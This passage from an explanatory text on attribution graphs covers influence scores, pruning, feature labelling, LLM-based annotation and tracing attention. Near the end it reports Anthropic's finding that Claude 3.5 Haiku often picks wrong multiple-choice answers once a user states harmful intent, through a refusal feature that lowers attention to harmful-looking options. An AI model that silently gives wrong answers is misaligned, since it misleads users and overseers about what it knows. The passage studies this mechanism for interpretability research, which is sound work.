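| "Texas" feature at "Dallas", through one attention head | 3 × 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.250 |
| Error node | | 0.15 | 0.050 |
| Embedding of "is" | | −0.5 | 0.167 |
| **Total** | | **2.0** | **1.000** |

The "Texas" weight of 0.25 could come from a head that puts half its attention on "Dallas", if the vector the head copies has a dot product of 0.5 with the target's encoder vector. The contributions add up to an input of 2.0 for the target. If the target's threshold is 1.5, its activation is 2.0.

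The contributions break down that input by source, but they do not directly show what would have happened without one of the sources. Without the "Texas" contribution, the input would be 1.25, which is below the threshold, so the feature would switch off completely instead of falling by 0.75.

To compare the importance of nodes across the graph, Ameisen and colleagues convert contributions into shares. They take the absolute value of each contribution, so that a negative one counts as much as a positive one of the same size, and divide each by the total. In the example, the total is 1.6 + 0.75 + 0.15 + 0.5 = 3.0, and "say a capital" has a share of 1.6 / 3.0 = 0.533. If the "say Austin" feature supplies 0.6 of the normalised input to the "Austin" logit, the influence of "say a capital" along this path is 0.533 × 0.6 = 0.32.

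Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a node with high influence may have pushed the logit down. Two large contributions that cancel each other out also both get large shares. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative contributions to zero. The total would then be 2.5, and the share of "say a capital" would rise to 0.64. Either way, a share is a convention for ranking nodes, and the edges in the finished graph keep their original signed values.

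### Influence along every path

A node can reach the output by many paths, so its total influence is the sum over all of them. Let $A$ now be the table of shares, with one row for each target and one column for each source. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the influence along two-step paths,

$$(A^2)_{o,s} = \sum_v A_{o,v}\, A_{v,s},$$

where $o$ is the output, $s$ the source and $v$ any node in between. The 0.32 above is one term of this sum. $A^3$ covers three-step paths, and so on. Adding them all up gives the influence matrix:

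$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

The series ends after a finite number of terms because every edge leads to a later layer, so no path can be longer than the model is deep. The expression on the right gives the same result with a single matrix inversion. If the graph has several output nodes, the software averages their rows of $B$, weighting each row by its token's probability.

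In the same example, suppose the "Austin" logit gets 0.6 of its normalised input from "say Austin", 0.3 from "say a capital" and 0.1 from an error node. The total influence of "say a capital" is then 0.3 directly plus 0.32 through "say Austin", or 0.62, slightly more than the 0.6 for "say Austin". "Texas" has an influence of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

These influence scores sum to more than one because each path counts toward several nodes along it. A node's influence therefore measures how much of the effect on the output passes through that node, and the influences of different features are not separate shares of the logit.

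### Completeness and replacement scores

Any path followed back from the output ends at an embedding or an error node. Features account for the whole route from the prompt to the answer if the path ends at an embedding, but they don't account for part of the computation if it ends at an error node. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much is missing, and Zhuo and colleagues give exact formulas for them.

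The replacement score is the share of total influence that starts at the embeddings:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\, \in\, \text{embeddings}} B_{o,e} .$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each feature or output node $v$, let $f_v$ be the share of its input that comes from anything other than errors. Completeness is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

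$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{o,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{o,v}},$$

where the output node itself has a weight of 1.

In the example, suppose that "say a capital" gets 90% of its input from embeddings and "Texas" gets 80%, with errors supplying the rest. The replacement score is the total influence that starts at embeddings, which is 0.62 × 0.9 through "say a capital", plus 0.15 × 0.8 through "Texas", plus 0.1 directly into "say Austin", or 0.778. For the completeness score, the shares of input that don't come from errors are 0.9 for the output, 0.95 for "say Austin", 0.9 for "say a capital" and 0.8 for "Texas". The score is their weighted average, 2.148 / 2.37, or about 0.91.

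Completeness came out higher, and it can never be lower than the replacement score. The formulas imply that

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{replacement}}{W},$$

where $W$ is the sum of the weights (2.37 in the example) and equals the average number of steps from the output back to an embedding or error. The replacement score subtracts everything that errors contribute anywhere along the way. Completeness spreads the same loss over all the steps, so a graph with longer paths gets a higher completeness for the same loss. This helps to explain why, on one prompt from a patent document, Ameisen and colleagues' CLT and per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

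Neither score measures whether a graph is readable. A graph built from all of a model's own MLP neurons has no errors, so its replacement score reaches 1.0, as Shabalin and Piotrowski note. The scores also depend on how many features are active. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, a CLT with 452 active features per token had a higher replacement score than one with 360, although its reconstruction error was larger. A fair comparison therefore needs similar numbers of active units. Both scores come from the local replacement model, so a high score doesn't show that the original model uses the same steps.

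### Pruning

A graph with thousands of nodes and millions of edges is too large to read, so the software removes most of it in two stages.

The software first ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the most influential ones until their combined influence reaches a threshold, by default 80% of the total. It then recalculates influence within the smaller graph and ranks the edges. An edge's score is its share of the target node's input multiplied by the target's influence. In the example, the edge from "say a capital" to "say Austin" scores 0.533 × 0.6 = 0.32. An edge that supplied all the input of a feature with an influence of only 0.01 would score 0.01, so it would be among the first removed despite being a strong connection. By default, the software keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score.

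With these settings, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by about 500. Ameisen and colleagues tried several node thresholds on one acronym prompt, apparently "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model should complete with "SG". After pruning, they count the removed nodes as errors, which lowers the completeness score:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
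|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduces completeness by 0.17, an average of less than 0.001 per node removed. Halving the graph to 27 nodes reduces completeness by another 0.12, or about 0.004 per node. The default graph is small enough for a person to study in one sitting, but almost a third of the input to its important nodes is unexplained. Some of that input was already missing before pruning because of transcoder errors, and pruning accounts for the rest. These figures are for a single prompt, and longer or harder prompts may need many more nodes for the same completeness.

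Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand to keep important paths while making graphs manageable, and they call the values arbitrary. Other researchers have made slightly different choices. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) keeps 80% of node influence but lowers the edge threshold to 95% of the total, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* drops every edge below a fixed size. A node missing from a published graph may therefore have been active and had a small effect. The sizes of two graphs are directly comparable only if both used the same thresholds.

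### Cost and long prompts

The trace needs a backward pass for every target node, and nearly all the targets are features, so the number of passes grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. The Haiku CLT averages 235 active features per token, which gives about 4,700 for a 20-token prompt and about 235,000 for a 1,000-token prompt. Each pass also has to cover the whole text, so the longer prompt needs 50 times as many passes, each over a text 50 times as long, for at least 2,500 times as much work.

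Memory use also grows quickly. At two bytes per entry, a full table of edges takes about 44 megabytes for 4,700 features and about 110 gigabytes for 235,000, which is more than most single GPUs can hold.

A study that needs many graphs takes a lot of computation, even if the prompts are short. Ameisen and colleagues limited their evaluation set to 260 prompts for this reason, and Zhuo and colleagues describe their evaluation on 100 prompts as substantial.

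Pruning will discard most of the graph, so Ameisen and colleagues expand it adaptively to avoid computing the parts that pruning would remove. The software first computes the edges into the output nodes, which shows which features affect the output directly. It then computes the edges into the most influential of those features, which reveals further features, and updates the influence estimates. It repeats this process, each time choosing the most influential features whose inputs it hasn't yet traced, until it has traced a set number. It treats untraced features like error nodes, as places where the explanation stops.

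*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for computing such graphs. According to its PyPI page, the default limit is 7,500 feature nodes, and the software handles 256 backward passes at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same limit on the Qwen3 models and reports running times from a few seconds for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

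With 360 active features per token, a 21-token prompt would exceed that limit. On longer prompts the software has to leave some features untraced, and it chooses them using estimates from an unfinished graph. If a feature affects the output mainly through many minor features, its influence will look small until the software has traced those, which it may never do. Adaptive expansion therefore works best when a few strong paths dominate, and has more trouble capturing a computation spread thinly over a long text.

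### Starting from something other than a token

The trace can start from any number that depends linearly on the residual stream. It usually starts from the logit of a single token, but that isn't always the right choice. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes an abusive message. The model may sensibly continue the report with "removed". A graph of that logit explains why the model chose the word, but doesn't directly explain how it recognised the abuse.

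Palit and colleagues start from the score of a linear probe instead of a logit. A probe is a direction in the residual stream, found by training a simple classifier on examples with and without some concept, such as toxic language. The score is the dot product of the stream with that direction, and it indicates how strongly the concept is present. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

On Gemma 2 2B, graphs traced back from a probe and from the next token's logit contained partly different features. Switching off the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph reduced the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Switching off those found only in the logit's graph changed the next token on every prompt and moved the score by less than 1. The separation was weaker for a probe trained to detect true statements, where switching off the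 features found only in the probe's graph changed the next token in 25% of cases. A graph that starts from a token can therefore leave out much of what the model computed about a prompt.

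## Labelling and reading a graph

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The software identifies each feature only by numbers, such as feature 3829 in layer 8. To explain the computation, a researcher has to work out what the important features respond to and what they do, group features with the same role, and follow the strongest edges between the groups.

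Ameisen and colleagues explain the process with an acronym. They prompted 18L, the 18-layer research model, with "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The acronym is fictional, so 18L is unlikely to have memorised it. "DAG" is a single token, so the model has to determine all three letters before it outputs any of them.

### Labelling a feature

The main evidence for a label is the set of texts that activate the feature. Ameisen and colleagues took these texts from public collections of documents and chatbot conversations. For each feature, their interface shows the passages that activate it most strongly and a sample that activate it more weakly, with the tokens where it was active highlighted. The weaker passages are a useful check because a feature whose meaning looks clear from its strongest examples often responds weakly to unrelated things.

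The interface also lists the output tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. The list covers only the feature's direct effect on the logits, so it tends to be more informative for features in later layers. If a feature's role is still unclear from the texts and tokens, its neighbours in the graph can help. For example, a feature that receives input from "Digital" and has strong edges to features that promote words starting with D probably carries information about the first letter.

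Input features are among the easiest to label. They are common in early layers and activate on a particular word or a small family of words. Several activate on "Digital", for example. Output features are common in late layers and promote a particular token or family of tokens. Researchers label them with "say", as in "say DAG". An output feature is typically active just before the token it promotes, so the highlighted words in its example texts may have little in common, and researchers have to label it by looking at what follows them.

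Many features in the middle layers are more abstract. They may respond to a situation, such as being partway through an acronym, and are harder to label because no single trigger word or promoted token identifies them. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable. They could still find a lot of structure in the graphs with imperfect labels.

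### From the words to "DAG"

People often read a graph backward from the output. In the acronym graph, one source of the "DAG" logit is a group of features labelled "say DAG". The groups that feed into it promote individual letters in specific positions. An underscore stands for any letter, so "say D_" promotes tokens that start with D, and "say _A" promotes tokens with A in second place. Another group, "say DA_", combines the two.

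These groups get their input from the words of the prompt. Attention heads copy information from "Digital" to the last token, where it activates "say D_". In the same way, "Analytics" activates "say _A", and "Group" activates features for its own first letter. The three paths lead to "say DAG" and from there to the logit. Each group also has a direct edge to the logit.

Besides getting the letters right, the model has to detect that it is writing an acronym and that the N is already there. The graph contains features for being in an acronym and for following an N at the start of one, and both raise the "DAG" logit. The word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing the attention patterns, an effect the graph doesn't show.

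### Why three features become one group

The "Digital" box in the simplified diagram stands for three features. Each responds to the word "digital", but in different cases and contexts. Those differences don't matter for the acronym, which uses only the word's first letter, D. The three features also have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge them into a supernode, a group of nodes that they treat as one unit.

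A grouping like this applies only to the prompt being studied. If the text were about cameras, the differences between the three features' contexts might be important, and merging the features would hide those differences.

Once the nodes are in groups, the software needs a strength for each edge between groups. Let $A_{t,s}$ be the share of feature $t$'s input that comes from feature $s$, as in the earlier calculation of influence. The edge from source group $S$ to target group $T$ is then

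$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t},$$

where $x_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose that "say DAG" had two features. One gets 90% of its input from outside the group, including 30% from "say DA_". The other gets only 40% from outside, including 10% from "say DA_", because the first feature supplies most of its input. The edge from "say DA_" is (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1) / 1.3, or about 0.24. A plain average would give 0.20. The weighting gives more importance to features that bring information into the group than to those that mostly repeat what another member has already detected.

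### Suppressing the groups

Ameisen and colleagues tested this reading in 18L itself by multiplying every activation in one group of features at a time by −1, while keeping attention patterns fixed. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_", as expected if that group combines the two letters.

With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost guaranteed by the connection between them, so effects further along the path are better evidence. Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at this strength, however, had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit. Ameisen and colleagues point out that "say _A" contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and that "say _A" reaches the logit through "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" did have an effect when they multiplied its activation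 by −5 instead.

For each test, the researchers also chose the range of layers that had the largest effect on the logit. Tuning the strength and the layers this way makes a positive result more likely, so the tests are better evidence for the direction of the arrows than for their size.

### Where judgement enters

Ameisen and colleagues group features by the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote or their edges, depending on the claim they want to make. They tried automatic clustering, using either the decoder vectors or the connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Grouping is, in their words, "inherently somewhat subjective," so another researcher could have drawn the diagram differently. They leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

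Some groups are quite mixed. In 18L's graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the Michael Jordan supernode contains features for the name "Michael", for the full name, for other celebrities, and for Jordan together with unrelated concepts. One of these features activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Including it is defensible because it carries information about Jordan on this prompt, but a reader who sees only the label would not guess it was there.

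Researchers also choose which features to leave out of the simplified diagram. Ameisen and colleagues often omit necessary but "boring" features, such as those that detect a maths problem in an addition prompt. They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagram explains. The completeness score describes the pruned graph, so a good score does not apply to a diagram with a dozen boxes.

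A label can also be much coarser than the features under it. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all of them. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts. A "say during" supernode would therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs with the same labels show the same mechanism.

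### Mistakes in labelling arithmetic

Researchers can't check most labels against a right answer, because nobody can list every text that might activate a feature. Addition is an exception because two numbers from 0 to 99 can be added in only 10,000 ways. Ameisen and colleagues recorded a feature's activation on every one and plotted the results on a square, with one number on each axis. A feature for sums that end in 5 appears as diagonal stripes. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 appears as a regular grid of dots.

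With these plots they found many mistakes in the labels they had given Haiku's features from example texts alone. For example, they had labelled an "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature as one for sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the texts. But 7 + 8 also ends in 5 and doesn't activate the feature. The mistake matters because a feature for the sum's last digit already holds part of the answer, while the 6-and-9 feature is an intermediate step towards it.

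The researchers also had trouble distinguishing features that track a number's rough size at different scales. They could not tell whether some features responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were just common in the dataset. They expect labels to be worse in less orderly areas, such as the dozens of features involved in refusing a request. A label like "harmful request" may cover several distinct steps that nobody has yet separated.

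### Public tools

18L is a private model, but researchers can use the circuit-tracer library on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library together with an interface on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internal features of language models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as Anthropic Fellows, and Decode Research built the interface.

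Hanna and colleagues describe an interface with four panels. The first shows the whole pruned graph, and clicking a node shows its strongest inputs and outputs in the second. The third shows the texts and tokens used for labelling. In the fourth, users build their own diagram by pinning nodes, naming them and merging them into supernodes. The web address stores the finished diagram, so researchers can share their reading of a graph by sending a link.

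To save memory, the library keeps the transcoders' decoders on disk until it needs them, and Gemma 2 2B runs on the free GPUs that Google offers through its Colab service. The library's PyPI page, which comes from a copy of the official code, listed these models for version 0.5.0 in May 2026:

| Model | Sizes (parameters) | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | per-layer and cross-layer |
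| Llama 3.2 | 1B | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | per-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | cross-layer |

Gemma 3 requires a slower, still experimental version of the underlying code. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced support for TopK transcoders trained at Meta, as well as Neuronpedia graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention. Every model here has open weights and at most 27 billion parameters.

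These tools make graphs much faster than people can read them. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, reported that Neuronpedia users had already generated more than 7,000 graphs. Fully annotating one can take one or two hours. The review lists automating this work as an open question.

### Automatic annotation

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them, which was the simplest approach they could think of. The graphs were of Gemma 2 2B with per-layer transcoders, and the annotator was GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model.

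GPT-5 mini first describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant. It sorts the remaining features in batches of 50, mostly into existing groups. Finally, it merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with around 585.

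The instructions now include much of the judgement described above. They limit group names to five words and forbid mixing features for a concept with features that promote the word for it. They also exclude features for grammar and punctuation unless these are central to the prompt. This suits questions about facts, but it could hide part of the computation on a prompt like "The keys on the cabinet", where the model has to choose "are" over "is".

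Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that the developers of circuit-tracer had annotated by hand. The prompts cover verb agreement, simple sums, currencies and an acronym similar to "DAG". For each group of features, a language model wrote a description and then took two tests. It had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group, and the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

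| Groups made by | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | | |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | | |

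The automatic groups did much better on the feature test, but the test favours them. GPT-5 mini formed its groups by comparing written descriptions, and groups whose members have similar descriptions score higher on the test. People may group features that have the same effect on the output, even if their descriptions differ. The test also takes its wrong answers from ungrouped features. When GPT-5 mini sorts the whole graph, it probably leaves fewer related features ungrouped, which would make the right answer easier to spot.

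On the text test, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored 72.0% and GPT-5 mini's groups scored 70.9%. This suggests that the automatic groups are about as coherent as the human ones.

Groups can be coherent and score highly without their labels explaining how the model got its answer. Patel and colleagues also ran their method on about 200 addition prompts, where earlier work on other models had found one path for the last digit and another for the rough size of the sum. Of 1,885 group names, only 12 described any arithmetic mechanism. About two thirds named symbols in the prompt, such as "plus sign", and most of the others described features that promote numbers. Yet in a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test.

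The method did better on questions like the Dallas one. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts asking for the capital of the state or country that contains a given place. In 97 cases, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. It missed the relevant features in two cases, and in the remaining case the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. The task is easy for this method because the intermediate step is a place name that appears in the feature descriptions, and the instructions recommend keeping groups for neighbouring states and nearby countries.

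Automation could be most useful for searching large numbers of graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and read the top ten themselves. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained groups for rivers although the prompt contains no mention of water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, but this needs testing because "North Fork" is a common river name and could activate river features without any plan.

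Unlike a human reader, GPT-5 mini isn't given a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges, and it doesn't search backward from the output. In the acronym graph, it could probably group the three "Digital" features from their descriptions, but nothing it receives connects them to "say D_". Patel and colleagues list these omissions among their study's limitations, along with having tested only one model, one set of transcoders and one annotator.

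Birardi and Paulo use a different approach called probe prompting. A language model writes short prompts, called probes, about concepts related to the original prompt, and the software groups features by how they activate on these probes. For example, a feature active on "Dallas" might represent Dallas itself or cities in general, and a probe that mentions Houston can help tell which. This tests a label on new text instead of relying on a few saved examples. But the results depend on the choice of probes, and English probes may reveal little about features active on a French prompt.

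## Explaining why attention moves information

Even with perfect labels, a basic attribution graph explains only one of the two parts of an attention head. The query-key (QK) part determines how much the head attends to each token, and the output-value (OV) part determines what it copies from a token. The basic graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it covers only the OV part, but on some prompts researchers mostly want to understand the QK part.

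### Two unhelpful graphs

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". This kind of copying, where a word recurs and the model repeats what followed it last time, is called induction. The graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the output. That edge correctly shows that the model wrote "Sally" because it had attended to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not to "visiting" or "sad".

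The second prompt was the multiple-choice question "In what year did World War II end?", with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B", and the graph linked "B" features on the option's letter to the "B" output. All three letters were available to copy, so the difficult part was choosing between them, and the graph doesn't show how the model did this.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) concede that this omission makes the original graphs "useless" for many prompts, and they propose a way to correct it.

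### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A head computes a score for every pair of positions and then converts the scores into attention weights. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at the position that attends (the query side) and $x_j$ is the stream at the position it may attend to (the key side), then, apart from a constant scaling factor,

$$s_{ij} = x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}} .$$

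The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's learned query and key matrices. The second formula is the softmax function.

The score is a product of two vectors, and a sparse autoencoder can write each vector as a sum of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\, \big(d_m\, W_{QK}\, d_n^{\top}\big) + \text{remaining terms} .$$

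Here $f_m(i)$ is the activation of feature $m$ on the query side, $f_n(j)$ is the activation of feature $n$ on the key side, and $d_m$ and $d_n$ are their decoder vectors. The part in brackets is fixed for each head. The remaining terms involve the autoencoder's learned offset and its reconstruction error. All the terms add up exactly to the score.

Kamath and colleagues tried a longer version of the aunt prompt, in which "Aunt Mary Sue" appears first and the text later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". Haiku completed it with "Sue". Suppose that one head has the following features at the last "Mary" (rows) and at "Sue" (columns). The numbers are invented:

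| | "Token after Mary", activation 2 | "Name of an aunt or uncle", activation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary", activation 2 | 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle", activation 3 | 3 × 2 × (−0.05) = −0.3 | 3 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 |

The four terms add up to 4.6, so the score is 5 if the remaining terms contribute 0.4. Most of the score comes from two matches, one between "Mary" and the token after "Mary", and one between two features for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Haiku, with two strong matches and no strong contribution from the other two pairs. They add that the actual score has many more terms, including a general bias towards attending to names.

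How much attention a position gets depends on how its score compares with the scores of other positions. If "visiting" scores 3 in the same example, 2 less than "Sue", then "Sue" gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much attention. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side lowers the score for "Sue" to 3.3, and the ratio falls to about 1.35. The feature therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two scores, although it supplied only a third of the score for "Sue". Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms, including negative ones, for every competing position, but they have no automatic way to find the important terms.

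Position also complicates the explanation, because many models use rotary embeddings, which change the query and key calculation depending on where the tokens are. Part of the score then depends on positional information that isn't in the residual stream, and so isn't in the features. Kamath and colleagues leave the role of position in the aunt example to future work, although it probably matters when a text names several aunts.

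### Finding the heads behind an edge

If 200 features are active on each side, a single head has 40,000 feature pairs for one pair of tokens. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size and examine the largest. They can also add up each feature's terms over all its partners, which reduces the list to 200 entries per side. In the example above, "token after Mary" has a total of 2.9, and the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side has a total of 1.7.

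A researcher also has to know which heads to examine. This is hard to work out from a graph built with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders, because one edge can sum billions of paths through chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer of the residual stream, so an edge never spans more than one attention layer. They describe the method for sparse autoencoders and say it extends easily to crosscoders, whose features can read from and write to several layers. Later Anthropic studies of Haiku's heads used a crosscoder, which had 10 million features according to *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026).

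Each edge between adjacent layers then has three parts: one through attention, one through the MLP layer and one straight along the residual stream. The attention part is a sum over heads, and the share of head $h$ is its head loading,

$$\text{loading}_h = z_s\, z_t\, \big(d_s\, W_{OV}^{h}\, d_t^{\top}\big)\, a^{h}_{ij},$$

where $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, and $a^{h}_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. A head has a large loading only if it attends to the source and also copies something that matters to the target. To explain an edge between two tokens, a researcher picks out the heads with the largest loadings and opens the list of feature pairs for each one.

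This dictionary lacks the linear steps that transcoders provide, so attributions through the MLP layers may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues had also tried two kinds of learned attention features that avoid long chains of heads, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the feature pairs showed in Haiku

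In the "Aunt Sally" case, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt. Their feature pairs suggested two overlapping searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. The token "Sally" doesn't itself indicate that Sally is an aunt, but an earlier set of heads had supplied this information. Those heads attended from first names to the titles in front of them, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and copied across the fact that the previous token was "Aunt".

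To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only where they entered the QK calculation of the chosen heads. This didn't change what the heads would copy from "Sally". Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". The test required changing 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing less than half as many was enough, so they suspect that later heads had been compensating.

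On the World War II question, the heads that selected the answer responded to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. They tended somewhat to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the text called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers checked this by weakening the feature on the text of option B and adding it to A or C. They could not fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" feature received input from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the rest of the path.

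The method also supported an earlier guess about antonyms. Haiku completes the French for 'The opposite of "small" is' with "grand". The original graph had edges from "small" to "large" but did not show what turned one into the other. The new analysis traced these edges to a limited set of attention heads that respond to features for "opposite" on the query side. When those features were suppressed, Haiku offered synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible".

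Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the fruit's colour and compares it with the one in the question, as they had expected. In both graphs, similar features on "banana" fed into the answer, and these features did not explain why the answers differed. The difference was in which heads attended to "banana", with one set doing so when the colour fitted and another when it didn't. The same heads seemed to check sums such as "18+5=23?", again without clear signs that the model had worked out the answer first.

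Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Changing it from "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several heads may have to signal a match before the model answers "Yes", while a single mismatch can be enough for a "No". All these results come from a few chosen prompts on one model, so they don't show how often the method works.

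### Harmful intent and wrong answers

A later study used feature pairs on a whole set of questions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary notes from November, reports that Haiku often gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question if the user first says they intend to do harm with the answer. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two options each and paired every one with a statement of harmful intent:

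| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% |
| With the harmful statement | 48.1% |
| With the statement, and one refusal feature steered negatively | 93% |
| With the statement, and a "harm detection" feature strengthened on the wrong answer | 81% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so at 48.1% the model seems to be failing to identify the right option rather than reliably picking the wrong one. Yet the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the model selects the right answer and reverses it late in its computation, because the heads that normally select the answer were often attending to the wrong option.

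The feature pairs point to the cause. On ordinary text, the refusal feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so the researchers call it "refuse and redirect". In these heads, it hardly interacts with the "correct answer" feature, but it interacts with features for harmful phrases in a way that lowers attention. In one of the heads, the interaction for this harmful-phrase pairing was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs.

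Since softmax only compares positions, penalising both answers equally would not change which one gets more attention. The mechanism can favour the wrong answer only if the right one appears more harmful. This fits the last row of the table, where making the wrong answer look more harmful restored most of the accuracy. However, weakening the same harm feature on the right answer did not consistently help. The model may represent harm across several features and layers, and reconstruction errors also interact with the refusal feature in ways that Anthropic has not worked out.

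A narrower test makes it less likely that negative steering of a refusal feature raised accuracy simply by making the model more compliant. When the researchers changed the feature only on the query side of some middle-layer heads, they got the same result, and attention in the answer-selecting heads moved back towards the correct answer. The base model, which has had no assistant training, gets all 129 questions right even with the harmful statements. The researchers don't know whether assistant training created this mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

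### The same heads on other text

Researchers usually label an attention head by what it does on the prompt they are studying. Luger and colleagues examined one of Haiku's answer-selecting heads across a broad collection of text, and none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head was also active when the model classified sentiment and in dialogue between two speakers. In each case it seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single general behaviour, but they have examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

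Another head clearly does several jobs. It measures the width of a line of text, connects the parts of long words, and links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. The feature pairs for years suggested a simple rule covering 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit they had not seen in the attention patterns or the feature pairs.

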